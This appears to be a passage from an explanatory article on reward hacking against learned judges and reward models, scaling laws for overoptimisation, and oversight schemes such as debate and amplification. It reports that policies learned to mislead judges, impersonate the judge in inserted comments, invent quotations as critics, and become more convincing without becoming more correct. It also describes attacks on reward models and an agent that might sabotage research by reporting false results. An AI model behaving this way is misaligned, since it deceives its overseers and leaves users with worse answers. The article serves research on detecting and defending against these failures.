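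- **Visual tasks:** When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistent accuracy rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Using a judge in training tests it harder, because the policy can keep trying new answers until it finds ones that the judge overrates. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained policies against those judges, and then had the large model score the policies' answers.

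Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking: its scores from that judge rose while its scores from the large model fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed this but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the large model, which at first looked like a success.

When the researchers read the answers of one such policy, however, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that misled the judges. The policy still beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers did not study human ratings, but a person who asked for an essay would be unlikely to be satisfied with a refusal.

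The reasoning judges may have copied this weakness from the large model, because their training included its written reasoning. Policies trained with judges that learned to reason without those examples fooled only those judges. Agreement with the large model did not predict which outcome occurred. One judge that did not reason, but had detailed marking criteria, agreed with the large model slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge (0.897 compared with 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained with it still learned reward hacking.

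### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

Developers can also apply adversarial training to reward models by finding answers that a model scores too highly, labelling them as worse and retraining. The difficulty is finding such answers without asking people to check each one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this:

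1. They trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers but the second one scored very low.
2. They kept only the answers on which the two models disagreed far more than they normally did.
3. They paired each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better.
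4. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch.
5. They attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Before using the method for training, the researchers tried the attack on three leading reward models and had four people compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if people preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower. The last column shows how often a language-model judge, Llama 405B, confirmed the reward model's error.

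| Reward model | Successful according to people | Successful according to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% |

Some of the answers that fooled these models had gibberish in the middle, and some had no punctuation. People judged the answers, which makes this unusually direct evidence of introduced weaknesses, although they saw only about 50 for each model. The middle row also shows the risk of using a language model to check the results. Llama 405B missed most of the errors that people saw, possibly because the same answers fooled it.

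Adversarial training made the reward models more useful for training policies. With human preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated version of the experiment, the policies' peak quality rose only a little, so the main benefit was preventing a later decline. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

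Tamber and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no second reward model. They penalised the reward model whenever an answer scored higher after they damaged its text or inserted an irrelevant sentence. They also trained it to withstand small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They then had a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare answers from policies trained with the hardened and ordinary reward models. In one comparison, it chose the answer from the policy trained with the hardened model 46.3% of the time and the other policy's answer 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. The policies trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting model, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

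Both studies relied on models to assess the policies. Given the results for Llama 405B and for reasoning judges, this is a real limitation, because a policy could have learned to get high scores from these models without giving people better answers.

### Combining several judges

A cheaper defence is an ensemble, in which several judges score each answer and the developer uses their average. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality plus an error s that all the judges share and an error u of its own. If the individual errors are independent, the variance of the average error for K judges is

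Var(s) + Var(u) / K.

If the judges' shared error and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, a single judge has a total error variance of 1. Averaging the scores of five judges reduces it to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5, because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

Some developers also lower an answer's score when the judges disagree about it. This helps when individual judges make errors, but not when every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, because their scores still agree. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for answers written to provoke disagreement. Unusually large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but always penalising disagreement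 mostly adds noise. Bukharin and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which ensembles of reward models slowed reward hacking without preventing it.

Their own attacks rarely worked on more than one reward model, but this is weak evidence that leading reward models share few weaknesses. The method searched for answers on which two reward models disagreed, so it would tend to miss errors that both made. Models from different companies do sometimes make the same errors. In one group of four similar spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, so a majority vote would have got it wrong. That question accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers in the group.

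### Attacks missing from the training data

Adversarial training teaches a model about the attacks its developer thought to include. With text, no simple rule covers the other possible attacks, and Zaremba and colleagues describe the result as a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

Howe and colleagues tested whether models trained to resist one attack could also resist variations of it. The training attacks added tokens at the end of a text. When the tokens appeared nine-tenths of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Size helped with a slightly different attack, but not with one further from the training.

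Tamber and colleagues compared reward models with 3 billion parameters trained against different attacks. The columns show the same four attacks as in their comparison of model sizes.

| Trained against | Spelling and word-order edits | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible replacement words | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
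| Spelling and word-order edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against unrelated sentences nearly eliminated errors on them but protected much less against edits. Training against edits barely reduced errors on unrelated sentences. None of the models was trained on plausible replacement words, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model.

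The success rates are high partly because the attacker could make many edits. Adversarial training made the attack harder. Against the combined model, an attack with plausible replacement words needed 83 edits on average, up from 49 without the training. That many replacements could also change an answer's meaning, and nobody checked whether people still considered the edited answers worse.

Tests with a weak attacker can make a defence look much better than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a model that ranks search results. Adversarial training against spelling and word-order edits cut the success rate of a limited search for successful edits from 72.2% to 9.3%, but a more thorough search still worked 78.0% of the time, down from 99.7%. Training a policy may involve millions of attempts to raise the score it gets from a reward model, so a reward model that passes a short test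 could still fail in use.

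## What happens when another system is trained to please a flawed judge?

A weakness in the judge that almost never appears in testing can affect most of the results once a search or training process starts pushing outputs towards high scores. Optimisation pressure is how hard that process pushes. Under light pressure, the judge mostly compares ordinary outputs, which it usually ranks well. As the pressure rises, more of the top-scoring outputs are ones that the judge badly overrates.

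### Picking the judge's favourite

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the judge, and an answer that does so always beats those that don't. The exploiting answer wins whenever the batch contains at least one, so

P(flaw wins) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

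Suppose the judge ranks all answers perfectly except those that exploit its flaws. An exploiting answer has a true quality of −5, while the true quality of the other answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers per prompt | Chance that the flaw wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
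| 10,000 | 63.2% | −1.74 |

Having more answers to choose from helps at first, because the best of 100 honest answers beats the best of ten. By 10,000 answers, the judge's flaw outweighs this benefit, and the developer would do better to pick an answer at random. Every row uses the same judge and differs only in the number of answers.

Ordinary random errors do much less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when a judge's score equals the true quality X plus independent, bell-shaped noise Z. Choosing a high score then selects partly for good answers and partly for lucky noise. For each extra point of score, the expected true quality rises by

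Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, true quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. A decline requires errors of another kind, such as the rare and very large ones in the table.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this decline, which they call overoptimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels, then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

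They measured how far a policy had moved from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for ten answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

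With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the change in true quality (the large model's score):

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training, while the small reward model's score is still rising.

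The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Optimizing against a reward model did less damage when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its performance peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

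The study used GPT-3-era models. It captured only the errors that the small models made in imitating the large one, so it leaves out human error. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

Earlier evidence comes from real raters. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and had people compare the summaries. Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With heavy optimisation, people's opinion of the summaries fell while the predicted score rose. Eventually, summaries with higher scores tended to be worse, and some were close to gibberish.

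Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move a distance K (measured as KL) and people have supplied M comparisons, its average gain is at most

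σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more optimisation can still help. When the term with M is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. The researchers therefore recommend increasing K only in step with log(pM).

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but peak quality grew very slowly under either formula. If peak quality were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

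### The KL penalty

Developers commonly limit overoptimisation with a KL penalty, a training cost that keeps a policy's outputs statistically close to those of its starting model. The policy is trained to maximise

average reward − λ × KL,

where a larger λ means a stricter penalty. The best policy for this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ).

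In the selection example, an exploiting answer has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose all honest answers get the same score, the exploiting one gets g points more, and λ is 1. The trained policy then exploits the flaw 1.5% of the time when g = 5 and 99.7% of the time when g = 15. Doubling λ cuts the 99.7% to 15%, but also halves the influence of every real difference in quality.

The penalty is most useful against exploiting answers that the starting model rarely produces. If they start as 1 in N answers, they take over once g/λ exceeds ln N, which is 9.2 for 1 in 10,000. A long string of gibberish is so improbable under a language model that the penalty may outweigh even a huge error in the judge's score. A fluent, confident, wrong answer is much more probable, so the penalty does less to prevent it. The penalty also holds back good behaviour that the starting model seldom shows.

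Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It let the policy reach a higher score from the small reward model at a given distance, but true quality at that distance did not measurably improve. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

No single limit on KL divergence is safe for every method. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift far without affecting its reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter its behaviour.

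### The dispute under FAR.AI's post

The other common remedy is to keep collecting human labels and retraining the judge. A long exchange under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by FAR.AI, addressed whether this is enough. The post argued that most plans for aligning AI systems rely on one model to train or check another, and fail if the main system exploits its helper. When the helper supplies the reward, training directly encourages such exploits. The post acknowledged that people can correct a reward model during training, but warned of a significant risk that the main system would find exploits faster than people could fix them.

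Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with the post in the comments. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo, defended it.

Greenblatt describes a loop in which the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers show samples of the policy's latest outputs to people, who mark the bad ones down, and the retrained reward model stops overrating them. The reward model may still have countless other flaws, but it only has to be roughly right about what the current policy produces. Each batch of labels makes a little more optimisation safe. On this view, if the reward model is fragile, developers only need more labels, provided that the people labelling are not fooled.

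In the selection example, optimisation makes the flaw more harmful but also much easier to find, which supports one step of this argument. A person labelling random answers from the starting model would find the flaw about once in 10,000 labels. After best-of-10,000 selection, 63% of the answers contain it, so the person would find it within a handful of labels.

Gleave came to accept much of this, agreeing in a later exchange that for ordinary training on human feedback, the problem amounts to needing more labels. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. They still disagreed about how many labels developers would need and, at least at first, about whether temporary rewards for bad behaviour do lasting harm.

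### How many extra labels?

Gleave suspected that a fragile reward model could make the number of labels needed grow exponentially rather than linearly. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 separate flaws. If each round of labels teaches it to avoid half of those that remain, ten rounds will remove nearly all of them, but if each round corrects only the one flaw that people happened to see, it will take 1,000 rounds. In that case, Gleave argued, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

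He pointed out that adversarial training deliberately searches for a model's errors and still leaves the model vulnerable. He saw no reason why the accidental search during policy training should work better.

Greenblatt replied that label costs were already acceptable, seemed to fall as models grew, and would fall further because companies had a commercial interest in reducing them. Gleave answered that training on human feedback had so far mostly drawn out abilities the starting model already had, and that teaching a policy to do something much better than people can would take many more training steps. He expected developers to keep collecting labels, but not fast enough to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model in the meantime. Greenblatt thought fresh labels would easily prevent this. They disagreed largely about what would happen on tasks harder than those developers were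 training models to do in 2023.

The formulas from the two scaling studies support different sides. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each. Adding up the stages gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the starting model, so the benefit grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as Greenblatt would hope. But the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, with the same α and β, which is close to the point in dispute. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

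The rule Aouad and colleagues propose looks more like what Gleave fears. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. But their model assumes that developers choose the comparisons before seeing how the policy changes. It also treats the quality of every response as independent, so labelling one response gives no information about similar ones. Greenblatt's loop depends on both targeting labels and learning from similar cases. Aouad and colleagues leave targeted collection and tests with human preferences to future work.

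Experiments with retraining are only partly reassuring. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and retrained their reward model on the growing set, yet heavy optimisation against it could still produce near-gibberish that scored highly. They deliberately optimised past the point where a developer would stop or ask for new labels, so the result shows that the reward model remained fragile, but not that repeated labelling and retraining fails. The gains from adversarially trained reward models suggest that a modest number of well-chosen examples can help.

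Greenblatt also raised the possibility of avoiding the reward model, as in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on human comparisons. Gleave guessed that this would hide the problem inside the policy instead of removing it, and suggested checking with the methods of Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues ran much the same check in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of policies trained this way. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This supports Gleave's guess, although GPT-4 is itself a learned judge, and some of the decline in how often it preferred the policies' answers could reflect its own errors.

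### When raters are fooled too

Greenblatt's loop works only if people recognise an exploit when they see one. He stated this condition and treated human fallibility as a separate problem, but the condition limits where his argument applies.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, using questions about long texts and programming problems whose correct answers they knew. They trained language models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

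For answers like these, more labels from the same raters would only train the reward model to copy their weakness. Raters with more time or with tools for checking the answers might make Greenblatt's condition hold again.

Gleave also discussed outputs too complex for people to judge. People cannot offer corrections for these, so developers would have to rely on schemes meant to extend human judgement, such as debate or iterated amplification. He thought the best hope was a judge that recognises inputs designed to fool it and answers "I don't know". He considered this a hard problem, but perhaps easier than full robustness.

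### Whether brief rewards leave traces

Gleave also worried about what a policy learns before anyone corrects the judge. If training rewards a bad behaviour for a while, it may build up some part of the policy that works against its developers' interests. Once people noticed the behaviour, later labels would penalise it. The penalty might remove the part responsible, or only train the policy to hide the behaviour better.

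Greenblatt found this unlikely. He expected a policy that exploited its reward model to be less useful rather than dangerous. He thought such failures would appear early, since they don't require a clever policy, and that companies would then have a strong incentive to fix them. He saw no reason why learning and unlearning a series of exploits should change how a policy behaved elsewhere. Gleave at first called lasting effects his central concern, but in the later exchange he said that they might or might not occur and that his view did not depend on the answer.

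*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers a way to look for one such effect, a general tendency to seek reward. It starts from the idea that a model that aims to please its grader should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers a certain style of code, and the model switches to that style. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore train the model further on made-up documents to instil opposing beliefs, so that it cannot satisfy both the grader and the people it is supposed to serve.

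Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this approach on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

This supports Gleave to some extent, since reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a general tendency and not just a collection of separate tricks. But it does not show that flaws in the grader caused this. A policy trained with a flawless grader might also learn to prioritize the grader, because doing so would always be rewarded. The comparison also does not show whether better labels would later remove the tendency.

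### An experiment that could settle it

Gleave suggested a procedure to help separate the two disagreements. Developers train a policy against the current reward model and collect human labels on its outputs. They then return the policy to its earlier state, retrain the reward model and repeat the stage, moving on only when the reward model agrees with people. The policy they keep has never been rewarded for an exploit that people could recognise. Gleave expected this to need many more labels and proposed using the number of extra labels to measure how serious fragility is. Greenblatt doubted that the procedure would bring any important safety benefit.

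An experimenter could test both views by training copies of the same policy in three ways on a task with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass hidden tests:

| Training method | Reward model | Policy after each batch of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | Retrained on fresh labels | Continues from where it is |
| Gleave's procedure | Retrained on fresh labels | Returns to its earlier state until the reward model agrees with the labels |
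| Direct scoring | None | Continues from where it is |

Counting the labels each method needs to reach a given true quality would address the first disagreement. If Greenblatt is right, the ordinary loop will need far fewer labels than direct scoring, and this advantage will last as the task gets harder. If Gleave is right, the advantage will shrink once the policy has to go well beyond what its starting model could do. The experiment would therefore need to include tasks that hard, and several sizes of policy and reward model.

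To test the second disagreement, the experimenter would take a policy from the ordinary loop and one of equal true quality from Gleave's procedure, then train both on a new task with a different flawed judge. If the policy from the ordinary loop started exploiting the new judge sooner, or sided with its grader more often in a test of opposing beliefs, that would show that its earlier rewards still affected its behaviour. If both policies behaved similarly, the result would favour Greenblatt.

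The labels should come from the hidden tests at first, so they are always correct. Repeating the experiment with labels from hurried human raters would then show how much of the remaining problem comes from the raters and how much from the model that imitates them.

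## Which oversight schemes depend on the learned judge being robust?

Oversight schemes put very different amounts of optimisation pressure on their learned judges. Some use the judge's score as a training target, while others train a model only to copy verdicts, or consult a judge after training.

| Scheme | What the learned judge does | What optimises against it | Weakness that would break it |
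|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A language-model judge scores a policy's answers in place of people | Training of the policy | Any weakness the policy can find, whether copied or introduced |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model learns from people who evaluate answers with the help of AI assistants | Training of the policy and of each assistant | An introduced weakness in any reward model, or a copied one if an assistant misleads the people |
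| Debate with a trained judge | A model that imitates human judges decides which of two AI debaters is right | Training of both debaters | Any consistent error that lets a false argument win |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | A model copies the answers of people who had help from its previous version | Nothing in training, though later searches may use the model's verdicts | Copied weaknesses, and those that each round of copying introduces |
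| Checks after training | A model inspects a finished system | Nothing directly, though repeated attempts to pass create some pressure | A blind spot that covers the fault in question |

### FAR.AI's risk ratings

In its 2023 post on vulnerable machine-learning systems, FAR.AI rated how likely a main system is to exploit the helper model that trains or checks it, and described the ratings as subjective.

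| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Recursive reward modelling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

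A system has a strong incentive to fool the helper wherever the helper supplies the training signal, because doing so earns reward. The incentive is weak in imitation learning, where training only pushes the system to match examples. The closest equivalent to reward hacking there is overfitting to the examples, which FAR.AI considered fairly harmless. However, imitation limits the system to roughly human performance.

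The system's ability to fool the helper depends on how much it knows about the helper, how often it can query the helper and how much computation it can use. Auditing tools get a low rating for ability because the system may have only a rough idea of the tests and cannot practise against them. In iterated amplification, the helper is a copy of the system itself, so the system may know its weak spots well. But the system has a reason to avoid them, since a question that makes the helper err produces a worse answer. The remaining danger is that an error in one answer spreads to all the answers that build on it.

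### AI feedback and recursive reward modelling

FAR.AI's table has no row for AI feedback. The closest row is reinforcement learning on a reward model, and a later experiment supports its high rating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of assessments that accepted it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

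The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human examiner would hardly mistake a candidate's remarks for their own, so this looks like a weakness introduced by the imitation.

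The policy started out slightly worse at the mathematics than its judge, which suggests that the "medium" rating for ability was too low. A policy can exploit its judge without understanding it, because the training process searches for exploits.

Recursive reward modelling repeats this arrangement at several levels. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, and a new reward model learns from their verdicts. If a policy exploits the reward model at one level, the result is a bad assistant, which may mislead the people who supply the labels at the next. The next reward model could then learn their errors from those labels, so that a weakness introduced at one level becomes a copied one at the next.

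Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, who proposed the scheme in 2018, thought that better reward models could solve this problem in principle. They saw whether this would work in practice as one of the biggest open questions about reward modelling. They pointed to successes in simple settings such as Atari games. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspected that the policies in those settings had not trained for long enough to find the exploits.

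### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each system is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that this helps only if the judge recognises them as flaws.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking. Their policy learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge read the solution and the criticism, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. More importantly, with a critic, the solver and the judge both stayed near their peak accuracy for much longer. This helps developers who lack correct answers, because they can't tell when to stop training.

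The researchers used a quarter of the normal learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would delay reward hacking even without debate, although it less obviously explains the higher peak. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew very long, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. The researchers restored the balance by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers add such limits.

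A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level debate reached with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that also improved the solver's accuracy, but in which the critic's reward hacking got worse.

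FAR.AI gave debate the same high rating as plain training on a reward model. These results suggest that debate can reduce the risk, but it also adds a second system with an incentive to exploit the judge.

Evidence from human judges may not apply to the models that replace them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

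Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters weren't trained against these judges, so the figures don't show how either kind of judge would hold up under optimisation pressure. Even without such pressure, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

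### What debate assumes about the judge's errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and a model that simulates human judges decides who wins.

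The argument allows for random errors by the judge, which should cancel out over many training examples. Systematic errors do not cancel, so it makes two assumptions:

- People's judgements have limited systematic error compared with the truth.
- The simulated judge has limited systematic error compared with those people.

A weakness copied from people could violate the assumption about people, and one introduced by the imitation could violate the assumption about the simulation. Developers could test people with trial debates on questions that have known answers, although the results may not apply to questions without known answers. For the simulation, Buhl and colleagues mainly consider the danger that the judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest showing that the model is incapable of such deception.

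The developer would also need to attack the simulated judge and compare its verdicts with people's, because a judge can have a weakness without intending to deceive anyone. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers as correct, and a test of its ability to scheme would not have revealed this.

A low average error rate gives little protection if debaters can choose what the judge sees. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, and a dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with 300 arguments, each ending in a different false claim. If the judge's errors on these claims are independent, the chance that at least one argument works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Training rewards the debater for finding one that works. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that a few errors by a judge can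 cause a large error in what a system learns.

Better debate rules can't fully make up for a bad judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. An honest prover can always win if small changes in these probabilities would not change the conclusion. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator wins on average with a similar amount of computation.

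The scheme still depends on judges assessing the smallest claims correctly. Buhl and colleagues add that judges who see only these claims may not notice when a term changes meaning between claims. They do not think anyone could make a strong version of their safety case yet, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification can avoid training a system against a judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two versions. In both, a person answers questions with help from a model M, which makes the pair more capable than either alone. Developers then train M on the pair's judgement and repeat the process with the improved M.

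In the imitative version, M learns to give the answers the pair would give. With unlimited training and perfect imitation, the result would be equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting one another. In the approval-based version, M learns to give answers the pair rates highly. This rewards M for misleading the person if it can, and the flaw affects later rounds because M also helps with the rating. But the approval-based version could be more capable, since people can often recognise a good idea they would not have thought of.

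Imitation removes the incentive to exploit the judge, but the model can still have both copied and introduced weaknesses.

### Security amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed security amplification as a remedy for the copied weaknesses. It uses many copies of a system to build a slower one that is harder to attack, meaning that it is harder to find an input that makes it behave badly. A new model then learns to imitate the slower system, and the process repeats. If each round doubled the difficulty of an attack, ten rounds would multiply it by about 1,000.

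Christiano's suggested method, meta-execution, prevents any single worker from seeing the whole input. Each worker handles a small piece or an abstract description and can question other workers about the rest. To exploit a worker's weakness, an attacker has to get the harmful material through this process to that worker.

Suppose a worker fails whenever it reads or even thinks of a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, one worker might see only that a sentence contains a list of words, each held by another worker. Others could work out that the sentence says some person is not doing some activity, without anyone putting the three words together. Workers can also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force an exact phrase. These defenses work only for unusual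 phrases, because workers would keep running into a common one, such as "one more", by chance.

A harder case is an argument that convinces people when it should not. Splitting it into words doesn't help, because someone eventually has to judge the reasoning. Christiano suggested judging it in the abstract, with one worker asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises and others examining each premise. If the argument still misleads the group, either one of the steps is misleading in itself, in which case the workers can break it down further, or the sequence of steps looks convincing when it should not.

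A clever enough argument might stay convincing at every level of abstraction. Attacking the group would then be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds were added. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and was not sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called unreasonable.

### When is a part simpler than the whole?

In a later essay, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to state the conditions for success more exactly. Imagine asking a person to think of a question at random, and let µ(Q) be the chance that they think of question Q. The complexity of Q is

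k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so questions that people are unlikely to think of count as complex. Suppose that half the time, the person thinks of a larger question and then picks one of the N smaller questions that would help to answer it. The chance of reaching a particular smaller question Q′ is then at least

(the sum of µ over all larger questions that lead to Q′) / 2N.

For example, the question of when an event happened could help answer many larger questions about its causes and effects. If 100 equally likely larger questions each have 16 parts, and this question is one of those parts in every case, it is at least 100/32, or about three times, as likely as any one of the larger questions, and therefore simpler. The method fails if a part reveals too much about the question it came from.

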